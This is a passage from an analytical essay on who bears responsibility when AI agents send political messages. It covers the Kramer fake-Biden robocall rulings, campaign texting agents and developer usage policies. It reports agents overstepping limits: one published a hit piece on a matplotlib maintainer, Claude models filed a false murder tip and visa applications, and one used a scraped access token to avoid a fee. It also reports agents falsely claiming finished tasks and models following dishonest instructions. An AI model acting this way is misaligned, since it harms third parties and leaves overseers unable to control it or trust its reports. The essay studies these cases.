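Kramer confirmed receiving the FCC's notice but never contested it, and he refuses to pay. Under the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on FCC fines, he has to pay only if the government wins a new jury trial, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains.

He ignored the League's lawsuit too. A defendant who doesn't respond concedes the facts in the complaint, so the court had only to decide whether those facts broke the law and what he owed. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc worked out the damages for each voter in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025):

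- $500 under the TCPA
- $1,000 under each of the two New Hampshire laws, for a subtotal of $2,500
- $2,500 × 3 = $7,500, because Kramer had acted willfully and knowingly

The court entered judgment for those amounts in November 2025, so Kramer owes the three voters $22,500. An award at the same rate for all 9,581 calls would have come to about $72 million. Kramer told AP that he hadn't responded because a jury had already acquitted him. That was a mistake because, as Saint-Marc had explained, the civil claims rested on different laws and a lower standard of proof.

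Saint-Marc also found Kramer liable under the TCPA, although he made none of the calls himself, because Voice Broadcasting and Life had acted as his agents. This supports holding the committee in the worked case liable for its vendor's calls, but nobody argued the other side, so the finding is weaker support than a contested ruling would be. The League of Women Voters called the judgment "a critical precedent". McAuliffe's March ruling is more useful to future plaintiffs because the companies' lawyers contested it.

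The judgment also bars Kramer from similar conduct anywhere in the country. Saint-Marc rejected a general order to obey the law as too vague and listed specific acts instead. One item forbids using an "automated telephone dialing system", as the TCPA defines it, to make election calls with faked recordings. Since *Duguid*, that definition generally doesn't cover calls made to a list of voters, as Kramer's were. Read literally, the item might not forbid what he did in New Hampshire, although the items on false caller ID and voter intimidation would.

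### The magician, ElevenLabs and the Phillips campaign

The League didn't sue the magician, and the FCC penalized only Kramer and Lingo. The magician cooperated, answering the FCC's subpoena and giving a sworn statement in the League's case. Kramer has said the magician didn't know how the recording would be used. But he must have known something about the plan, because Kramer emailed him that "we are launching around 6pm on Sunday", and the script included an instruction not to vote. Still, he may have assumed that a consultant with decades of experience had permission, and he didn't choose which voters to call or what caller ID to use.

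ElevenLabs wasn't a defendant either. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that the company had suspended the account behind the recording. As is typical for a developer, it could cut off a customer afterward, but nothing in the FCC's findings suggests that it knew about the calls beforehand. A plaintiff could have argued that it should have blocked clones of a sitting president's voice, but no court considered that argument in this case.

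The Phillips campaign denied any involvement. Kramer said the campaign "had no idea" and had hired him under a separate contract to get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. If so, agency law gives little reason to hold the campaign responsible. The campaign didn't ask for the calls, and they had nothing to do with the work it had hired him for. They also claimed to come from Biden's side, so voters had no reason to think Phillips had sent them. The campaign could have become responsible by learning of the calls and accepting the benefit, but it distanced itself from Kramer.

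### If an agent had chosen the message and the number

Suppose Kramer still hires Voice Broadcasting, supplies the list and sets the time. But his only instruction to an AI agent is to prepare a call that will hurt Biden in the primary, and he doesn't check the result. The agent writes the same script, clones Biden's voice and takes Sullivan's number from the FEC's website.

| Finding | What it depended on | If the agent had chosen |
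|---|---|---|
| FCC's $6 million fine | Kramer knew the number was false and meant to defraud and cause harm | Fails, unless he learned about the number and let the calls continue |
| $500 under the TCPA | An artificial voice, no consent and no valid opt-out | Survives |
| $1,000 for not naming the sponsor | Delivering the message, or knowingly causing its delivery | Survives against the company that delivered it; uncertain against Kramer |
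| $1,000 for hiding the call's origin | A knowing misrepresentation | Fails against Kramer |
| Tripled damages | Willful or knowing conduct | Probably fails |
| Voting Rights Act violation | An attempt to intimidate voters | Uncertain |
| Lingo's $1 million settlement | A top rating for a number that Lingo hadn't checked | Unchanged |

Each voter's award against Kramer would fall from $7,500 to somewhere between $500 and $1,500. The case for the fine would weaken most, because the FCC relied on what Kramer himself had written and said. He told investigators that he had picked Sullivan's number deliberately and that "I don't do anything by accident". An agent's logs might show that it picked a local number because people are more likely to answer one, but that wouldn't prove that Kramer intended to deceive anyone. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards could make Kramer responsible anyway,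 but current caller ID law requires a person to have that intent.

The Voting Rights Act claim could go either way. The three voters weren't fooled, so they argued that Kramer had attempted to intimidate them, and an attempt normally requires a purpose to intimidate. Kramer wanted to hurt Biden, which isn't the same as wanting to frighten people out of voting. A voter who had stayed home for fear of losing her November vote would have a better claim, because courts judge intimidation by how a reasonable person would understand the message.

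The case against the calling companies depended on what Voice Broadcasting's own staff knew. If they had still listened to the recording and suggested the opt-out line, the case would hardly change whether a consultant or an AI agent had written the rest. But if the agent had also written that line and sent the file straight to the dialing system, the best evidence against the companies would disappear.

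The worked case differs even more from the New Hampshire calls. Its agent doesn't fake caller ID or impersonate anyone, and a wrong closing time threatens no one, so a voter who got it in an AI call to her mobile phone could recover only the TCPA's $500 for the call itself. The rule the FCC applied to Lingo requires a company to check a fact before vouching for it, regardless of anyone's intent. If that rule covered polling hours, it would help more than any other rule applied to the Biden calls.

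## AI agents that campaigns have used, 2023 to 2026

Kramer's recording played the same words to everyone who answered. More than a month earlier, a congressional campaign in Pennsylvania had started calling voters with an AI that could respond to what they said. Most of what is known about such agents comes from the companies that sell them and the campaigns that wanted publicity for using them.

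### Ashley and Dean.Bot

Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat, used the AI caller Ashley in her 2023 campaign for Congress. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Ashley had made thousands of calls by mid-December and tailored each one to the person who answered. The companies that built it said no other campaign in the world had used such calls, and they planned to sell the technology to more candidates. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* counts Ashley among the "firsts" of that election cycle, some of which were publicity stunts. Because of the publicity, anyone who followed the race knew which campaign was responsible for Ashley's calls.

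The next case came in January 2024, the same month as the fake Biden call, and involved Dean Phillips, the candidate Kramer had worked for. A super PAC supporting Phillips had the start-up Delphi build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated him. OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning, so it barred Delphi from its platform, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. The super PAC lost only the chatbot and reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, which OpenAI could not switch off.

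### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

The best-documented deployment since then was in the April 2026 election for a ten-year term on the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, won easily. An outside group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group had previously raised $5 million to support three justices in Pennsylvania. Joe Bachman, its cofounder, told Wisconsin Public Radio that he turned to Convos after seeing that, less than two months before the election, most residents still didn't know whom to vote for.

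The opening text invited questions about Taylor's record and introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". "Virtual assistant" is vaguer than "AI", but it lets the recipient know that software will answer.

The figures for the deployment come from Defend Our Courts, which told the station that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, a response rate of just under 1 percent. Deseret News later reported similar totals and said the conversations took less than three weeks. Neither account gives the cost.

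According to Deseret News, the vendor, Convos, gave the agent Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and "election details voters asked about". The committee in the worked case, by contrast, gave its agent no information about when the polls closed.

Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product differs from ChatGPT and Gemini, which use large language models to create new content. He probably meant that the client supplies its facts. An assistant that answers open-ended questions in any language, as he advertises, would be very hard to build without a language model. Neither news account names the model, so the public can't tell which developer's rules applied. If the model was OpenAI's, the whole deployment broke OpenAI's rules.

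Taylor's campaign said that it couldn't control outside groups and that voters should "independently examine" the candidates, which left the people who received the texts to check them. Bachman and Carroll both defended the project publicly, so voters who followed the news could find out whom to contact with a complaint. Nobody reported a mistake, so neither had to answer for one.

Neither account mentions whether anyone checked the conversations for mistakes, though checking would have been cheap. At one minute each, reading 10,000 conversations would take as long as reading every text in the worked case and cost about the same, $3,300.

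It is also unknown whether the texts won Taylor any votes. She won by a wide margin, only a tiny share of the electorate replied, and those willing to chat with a campaign's assistant may already have differed from other voters.

### Texting in the midterms

By July 2026 Convos had worked with roughly 50 campaigns that year, up from 10 in 2025, according to company figures in NPR's report. Another vendor, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per hundred texts, close to the rate in Wisconsin. But Vector Political also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. Both statements can be true if most people got several texts, or if the company counts a conversation only after a few exchanges. Outsiders can't compare vendors' results without knowing how each vendor defines its terms.

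Eric Wilson told NPR that a human usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. The human leaves just as the conversation becomes unpredictable. Some systems bring a person back in. According to a promotion in MFStrategies' *The Impact*, Convos (then called PubSent) tags every reply by sentiment, topic and level of support, so staff can see who needs a human follow-up. Staff could use those tags to find angry or promising voters, but wouldn't be able to find someone who had politely accepted a wrong answer.

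Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, decided to use AI chatbots to text voters because he wanted more people to feel that the campaign had listened to them. He is one of the few candidates to have explained such a decision under his own name. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block data centers that lacked local support. He said that using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

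Most clients prefer to keep their use of AI agents quiet. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR that candidates don't want rivals to learn their methods, and that nobody knows yet how the public will feel about the technology. This secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because a candidate who doesn't want voters to know about an agent is unlikely to disclose its mistakes.

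Vendors encourage campaigns to disclose that they use AI but generally leave the decision to them, unless a state requires disclosure. Andrew Missey, a cofounder of Convos, told Campaigns & Elections that some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting with an AI, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

Companies that sell texting by human volunteers are more critical. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR that he doesn't think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, even with a disclaimer. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worried about false information and about people leading a chatbot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice. Both men compete with the AI vendors, but Rifkin raises a valid concern that the worked case omits. A hostile recipient may cause an error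 on purpose and publish the screenshot. She would then share responsibility for the words with the campaign, which let a system that strangers could manipulate speak for it.

AI phone calls seem to be rarer. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* in April 2026, more than two years after Ashley, still described agents that persuade voters by phone as a future development. Robocall law may partly explain this, since campaigns need consent to call a mobile phone with an AI voice but usually don't need it to send a text. The 10,000 calls in the worked case are therefore less typical of 2026 than the 40,000 texts.

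Some campaigns have also started building their own software. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in technology for Democrats, described a congressional campaign whose two engineers built a system for canvassing, phone banking and events. The system placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call, and staff could use Claude to query the campaign's data. Higher Ground Labs did not say that an AI spoke on those calls. If such a campaign built an outreach agent, it would be both deployer and vendor, so it would have nobody else to blame for a missing safeguard. It would also lack the experience of a vendor that had seen the same mistake at many other campaigns.

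### Why errors may stay hidden

The accounts by Wisconsin Public Radio, Deseret News and NPR don't describe any false answers from a campaign's texting agent, or any complaints to a regulator about one. Through November 2026, no court or agency was widely reported to have penalized a campaign for what such an agent told a voter. The closest example in these accounts involves an ordinary chatbot. Matt Lusty, a Utah consultant, told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom a "MAGA Republican" should support, and it recommended a candidate because of a Donald Trump endorsement that didn't exist.

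The lack of reported mistakes is weak evidence that the agents are accurate. Each false answer reaches one voter, and a voter who believes it has no reason to complain. The vendor and the client have the transcripts, but publishing an embarrassing one would hurt them both. The FEC couldn't have penalized anyone in 2026 because it had no quorum. If the Wisconsin agent had made a serious mistake in 1% of its conversations, it would have misled about 100 people, and reporters could easily have missed all of them.

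Vendors' figures don't measure accuracy either. They count texts, replies and the length of conversations. Santalucia told NPR that some people talk to his company's agent "for hours", which perhaps gives it many chances to be wrong. To calculate an accuracy rate, someone would have to compare a sample of answers with the candidate's record and the official voting information, and none of the vendors quoted in these reports gives such a rate.

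Outsiders could do some of this checking. Carroll told Deseret News that anyone who gets a text from Convos can reply at any time during the campaign. A newspaper could have a few dozen recipients ask the agent the same ten questions and compare the answers, but it could not find out what the agent had already told other recipients.

Schneier on Security suggests that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not be known until 2027 or later. It points out that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign played down its use of data, and that the public learned only afterward how much the campaign had relied on the firm Cambridge Analytica.

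### What the developers allow

Regulators are mostly absent, so a developer's terms of use can be the only rules anyone enforces before an election. The main developers disagree about what those terms should permit.

OpenAI lets campaigns use its models for internal memos, research, data analysis and compliance, and for speeches or scripts that a person will deliver. It prohibits using them to produce or distribute campaign messages at scale. A staffer can write a phone script with ChatGPT and read it to voters, but she can't have ChatGPT text it to them. The ban covers every user, including people who don't work for a campaign, and applies to messages that openly support a candidate or imply support. OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt.

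OpenAI's terms of service matter more than they once did. Fortune (2025) reported that when the company revised its Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing serious dangers from its models, it said it would address the risks of persuasion by restricting political use in those terms and monitoring for violations.

Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules. In 2025 it replaced its blanket ban on campaign content with narrower bans on deception and voter targeting, after users complained that the old rule got in the way of policy research and political writing. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the blanket ban on personalized vote targeting also ends on November 12, 2026. An agent that sent honest messages to recipients it chose itself could therefore have broken Anthropic's rules on election day but complied with them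 nine days later.

The same revision gathered the company's rules on deception into one section. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the section covers attempts to hide who is behind a message for political or commercial purposes. A committee that concealed its role would risk violating this section even where no law required a disclaimer.

The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but lets them use Google's Gemini, Axios reported. Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, banned deceptive claims about democratic processes but had no general ban on campaigning.

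| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic, from November 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a speech for the candidate | Allowed | Allowed |
| Texting voters automatically | Banned | No blanket ban; deception is banned |
| Choosing which voters get which message | Banned | No blanket ban |
| Hiding who is behind a message | Banned | Banned |

### Enforcement by cutting off access

Both companies can suspend or close an account that breaks their rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also provides for warnings and for slowing a customer's access. It binds businesses that build on Claude, customers who get it through a cloud provider, and the end users of products that contain it. Read literally, end users include voters who text back. A committee would be bound even if only its vendor had an account.

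Violations of Anthropic's election rules seem to be rare, at least where the company has counted them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.002 percent, or five in 250,000, broke the rules. But the published shares describe Claude.ai, the consumer app, and a texting vendor would normally connect its own software to the model, so the study provides very little evidence about outreach agents.

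Losing access to a developer's model is a serious penalty for a vendor in October, when dozens of clients depend on it. As the Delphi case showed, it does less harm to the client who wanted the messages, and a vendor can prepare by keeping a second model ready. A developer also can't fine anyone or compensate a voter, and it usually doesn't have the phone numbers needed to send a correction.

The developers have done more to guard against wrong voting information in their own apps. In October 2026 OpenAI added registration deadlines and voting locations to ChatGPT, using data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects it with election officials. Anthropic shows Claude.ai users a banner that directs them to the same nonprofit's voter guide. A texting agent built on either company's model would need its own connection to such a source. But the apps show that the safeguard is practical,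 which makes it harder for a vendor to justify leaving it out.

### What vendors' terms say

Vendors' contracts tend to place responsibility on the client, though such terms, like an indemnity, don't bind voters. Beep, whose platform serves political and civic groups, makes the customer responsible for "all activity under its Account" in its *Platform Terms of Service*. The clause lists AI agents alongside volunteers and contractors. It appears beside rules on passwords and access keys, so Beep may mainly have had in mind agents that customers connect themselves, but the wording is broad enough to include agents that Beep supplies.

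Carroll has made a similar point about the work itself. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, he wrote that every incoming message raises the question of "who owns it", and he urged campaigns to assign that responsibility before the replies arrive. Following this advice would close much of the gap in active responsibility. But his first example of a reply is a voter asking for a polling location, and a vendor that knows voters ask this can't easily argue later that nobody could have foreseen the question. He also warned that "a rushed answer can create more damage than no answer at all", although he sells answers within 30 seconds.

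### The worked case under private rules

If the agent in the worked case ran on an OpenAI model, the committee and the vendor broke OpenAI's rules with the first text, before anyone heard a wrong closing time. If it ran on Claude, the outreach itself might be acceptable after November 12. Anthropic prohibits spreading misleading information about voting, but it's unclear whether that covers unintentional mistakes. Under a contract like Beep's, the committee would be responsible to the vendor for the 600 errors, even though the vendor was better able to prevent them.

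The person at home who forgot about their agent has no vendor, but they may have an account with a developer. OpenAI's ban on campaign messaging applies to them too. If the company detected the messages, it could close the account, which would stop the agent. This would help voters more than most legal remedies, because nobody would have to find the owner or wait for a court. It wouldn't work if the agent ran on a downloaded model.

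## Incidents in which agents acted without instructions

The forgotten agent at home is invented, but in 2026 several real agents wrote to people or public bodies without any human telling them to. None of these incidents was election outreach, and they can't show how often agents do this or whether it would change anyone's vote. They also differ from the worked case, in which the committee and the person at home both told their agents to contact voters and only the content of the messages went wrong. They are still the best evidence for the "nobody" answer because they show how an agent with an ordinary job came to send a message nobody had asked for, and what its operator did next.

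### An attack on a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The change, sent from an account called crabby-rathbun, was meant to make the library faster. Willison (2026) noted that it answered a request labeled "Good first issue", a label projects use to mark easy tasks for newcomers. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, a memory and a schedule. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project doesn't accept contributions from autonomous agents.

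The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Scott Shambaugh, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused him of insecurity and prejudice. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had used his earlier contributions to portray him as a hypocrite. Shambaugh found obvious factual errors in the post. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

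404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that the technology site Ars Technica had withdrawn its article about the affair, which contained quotes fabricated by AI. Readers knew that mistake was Ars Technica's, but for days nobody knew who was behind the blog post.

### The operator

The person running the agent eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reprinted their statement in an essay archived in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to blog about its work so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent told them about a comment on a contribution, they usually replied "you respond,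 dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. After complaints came in, they told the agent to act more professionally. It kept running for six days after the attack.

The agent's character came from a file named SOUL.md, which contained the description "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and push back against bullying. One line was "Don't stand down." The agent was not to be nasty or leak private information, but "everything else is fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anybody and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. It also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

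Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the post on its own, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break and wrote long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But an anonymous operator could have made up both the statement and the file. Logs might have shown whether the agent acted on its own, but the operator deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

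Even if the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is right, it is hard to conclude that nobody was responsible. If the operator wrote the combative lines, a combative post was foreseeable. If the agent added them, the operator had let software rewrite its own instructions and hadn't read the new version. Either way, the post traces back to the operator, who had told the agent to stop asking. Once the complaints arrived, the operator also knew what the agent had done, so leaving it running was a human decision.

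Shambaugh did not know who had deployed the agent. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun". No developer could easily have stepped in either, because the operator switched between models from several companies and no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

### What open-source projects require

In *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, Manita and Amari (2026) compared the AI rules of six open-source organizations. Only matplotlib and LLVM, a compiler toolkit, had rules for agents that act alone. Matplotlib bans their contributions and provides for banning the account and reporting it to GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Under LLVM's rules, a contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable", and must be able to answer reviewers' questions about the work. The other four made "the contributor" responsible without addressing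 cases where there is no human contributor.

Matplotlib's ban was in force before the attack. SymPy, a mathematics library to which the same agent had submitted code, had no such rule, and its policy was written on the assumption that a person was in charge. Someone on its mailing list pointed out that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment on February 13. SymPy closed the proposal without adopting it, and the issue he had raised was still open in May.

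A ban like matplotlib's works even if nobody finds the operator, because the project can refuse the code. But it protects only what the project controls, so it couldn't keep the blog post off the internet. LLVM's rule would suit campaigns better. Under it, a committee would count as the author of every text and would have to be able to explain each one to the voter who received it. The rule would protect voters less than it protects LLVM, because LLVM can reject a contribution if its author won't answer questions, but a voter has already read the text by the time she asks.

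### A murder tip and twenty visa applications

Anthropic ran the agent that sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and disclosed the incident on October 9, 2026, in a report on unintended actions by its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, then submitted the form.

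Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't prohibited submitting forms. Most people given the same job would have realized that they shouldn't invent evidence in a murder case. A list of prohibitions, however, covers only what its author thought of. A committee could similarly forbid its agent to insult voters or ask for money and not think to include polling hours. A list of permitted topics is safer because any topic the author forgot remains prohibited.

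Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's own report gives October 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their records showed the tip marked as spam, so no detective had seen it, and they hadn't known about it until Anthropic told them. If an agent gave voters a wrong closing time on November 3 and its operator took 72 days to notice, the operator would find out on January 14, when a correction would be useless.

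Anthropic wrote that Claude seemed to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that blocked the reported actions in tests. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic was also changing its training. Neither account quotes Anthropic explicitly accepting responsibility, but the company reported itself, explained what had happened and told the agencies concerned. This gave the police a company they could hold to account, which is worth more than the apology Shambaugh got from MJ Rathbun's operator, who stayed anonymous.

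Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent checks. He has a point, since the public learned of the tip only because the company investigated and published what it found. A vendor trying to win an election for a client has less reason to investigate or publish.

Among the actions disclosed that week, a batch of visa applications came closest to lobbying an official. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that an Anthropic test model had submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them. A visa application is a request for officials to act, but not an attempt to change anyone's political views. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent came closer to persuasion when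 it invented online personas to get malicious code into a real project, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*.

Anthropic attributed most of the behavior in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. An outreach agent that behaved the same way might respond to a carrier's block by looking for another number to text from. Someone would have told the agent to reach undecided voters and given it the means to get new numbers, though no one would have told it to switch numbers when blocked.

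### How much agents do on their own

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and, in several cases, reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

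OpenClaw agents did surprisingly little unprompted. The software can wake an agent every 30 minutes or at set times, so an agent could in principle work toward a goal for weeks. But people started most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Software bugs may explain part of this, and newer models can work unaided for longer. Still, it suggests that MJ Rathbun acted independently partly because its operator had told it to schedule reminders for almost everything and to answer people without asking first.

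The study uses "owner" for the person who sets up an agent and can revoke its permissions, "provider" for the company that supplies the model, and "non-owner" for everyone else. In the worked case, the committee and the vendor share the owner's role, the developer is the provider, and the voters are non-owners. Shapira and colleagues describe responsibility for the harm such agents cause as unresolved, though they use the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions.

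Their results show that agents sometimes obey non-owners, which supports Rifkin's worry about recipients who manipulate a campaign's chatbot. They also show that agents report completing work they haven't done, so a committee can't rely on its agent's reports. It might tell the agent to correct the 600 wrong closing times, receive a confirmation, and never learn that no corrections went out. To show that it had taken reasonable care, the committee would need to check the actual messages.

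### Finding the operator

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person to hold responsible. The paper proposes making agents "addressable", so that others can identify an agent, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. An agent could get its address by registering with a trusted authority, or it could have a cryptographic address, which would let it sign messages that others could verify but not forge. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity one of its priorities in February 2026.

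Their model is the law of the sea. A court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for the damage it did, even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software. Seizure works for ships because they are valuable and hard to copy, but the agent in the variant might have only a few dollars of credit left. Voters mainly need the agent to stop contacting them, and a phone carrier can block its number without anyone treating the software as a legal person.

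The MJ Rathbun case also shows that having a way to contact an agent isn't enough to identify the person behind it. The agent had a stable name, an account and a blog, and Shambaugh could write to it at any time, but the account wasn't linked to a human being. Registration could supply that link if somebody verified the details. Lingo gave the fake Biden calls its top rating on the basis of a one-page form, which shows that a label is of little use without that verification.

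Requiring the people behind agents to register would limit the anonymous speech that *McIntyre* protects. A register of everyone who runs a political agent would also be a tempting target for hackers or a vindictive official. Requiring people to register before they speak is even harder to defend. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a village's rule requiring a permit to go door to door for a cause, partly because it ended canvassers' anonymity.

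A less intrusive register would show voters only a code, and a judge would decide when to reveal the name behind it. Courts already do something similar when a plaintiff wants to unmask an anonymous internet user. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to try to notify the user and produce evidence for the claim, and then weighed the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Lawmakers could also exempt small senders. With a threshold of 500 messages in 30 days, like the one for phone banks, an agent making 40 calls a day would have to register on its thirteenth day.

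Retained logs would record what the operator told the agent to do, and might have shown which of Shambaugh's three explanations was true. But an operator who keeps the only copy can delete it, and a copy held by someone else would contain replies from voters who never agreed to have their political opinions stored. Keeping the operator's instructions and the outgoing messages for a few months, and discarding the replies sooner, would protect voters better but make it harder to prove that a prankster had misled the agent.

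None of this would catch a determined liar, who would run a downloaded model and register under a false name or not at all. The person in the variant is just forgetful, and would probably fill in a form if the phone company required one to activate a number. An expiry date would be the most useful feature for them. If the registration lapsed after 30 days unless they renewed it, the carrier would stop delivering the messages in the fifth week without anyone needing to learn their name.

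### When the operator meant nothing by it

Even an operator who has been identified may lack the knowledge or intent that an offense requires. In Pennsylvania it is a crime to pretend to have information about an offense, but only if the person knows they have none. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip in July. Charges under laws against false voting information would fail against the person at home for the same reason, even if investigators identified that person on the first day. Rules that don't require intent, such as the TCPA, would still apply, and so would California's ban on blaming the AI.

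After Anthropic's disclosure, Curi and colleagues reported, the White House's task force on advanced AI told AI companies that they must report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It called this "not optional" but didn't specify any penalties. Such a duty doesn't depend on intent, so if it applied to campaigns, a committee that discovered the 600 wrong closing times would have to correct them at once.

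But the duty begins only when someone discovers the problem, and a person who has forgotten their agent won't discover it. They would need an earlier duty to check on the agent or set an end date. Otherwise they have an excuse until a complaint reaches them, as complaints reached MJ Rathbun's operator in February. After that, they know the agent is running and what it tells people, and they are responsible for every message they let it send. A reply address that forwarded complaints would be enough to inform the operator, even if the voter never learned who the operator was.

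## Experiments and surveys on delegation and blame

MJ Rathbun's operator gave an agent a broad goal and told it to stop asking questions. The committee in the worked case similarly asked only for votes. Experiments have tested both how this kind of delegation affects the person delegating and whom other people blame afterward.

### Vague goals and dishonest results

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people to report die rolls that no one else could see. Each point earned a cent, so ten honest reports would earn an average of 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. The 597 participants in the first experiment either reported the rolls themselves or gave software one of three kinds of instruction for doing so.

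| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
| Software following rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Software trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| Software pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

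In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the software. About half of them did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Writing a rule that turns every two into a six is obviously cheating, but someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the software. Even so, when a separate group looked at the three sets of examples, their most common prediction of what the software would do was correct each time.

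This is a problem for anyone who uses Matthias's premise of unpredictability as an excuse. The participants who chose "maximize profit" couldn't have predicted each of the ten reports, but they had good reason to expect the reports to be too high, and knowing the direction of a machine's bias is often enough to make someone blameworthy.

A committee that asks its agent only for votes has also set a goal and left the method open. If the agent wins votes with a false claim about the rival candidate, the committee benefits without having asked anyone to lie. The comparison is imperfect because a campaign can win votes honestly, whereas misreporting was the only way to earn more from the dice. Turning the dial toward profit therefore amounted to a request to cheat. The dice experiments also don't explain the wrong closing times, because the committee gained nothing from that error.

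In a separate test, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the dice task in ordinary language, which is how campaigns usually instruct their agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did so no more often when instructing a machine than when instructing a human. This result is a better guide to how campaign staff would behave than the 85 percent who cheated with the dial.

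The larger difference was that the models followed dishonest instructions more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 people and four language models. When an instruction called for full cheating, the models complied about 95 percent of the time in the dice task and 60 percent in a second task, where cheating meant underreporting income and so shortchanging the Red Cross. The people complied only 25 to 40 percent of the time, although refusing cost them money. A campaign that replaces volunteers with software therefore loses people who might have refused to lie for it.

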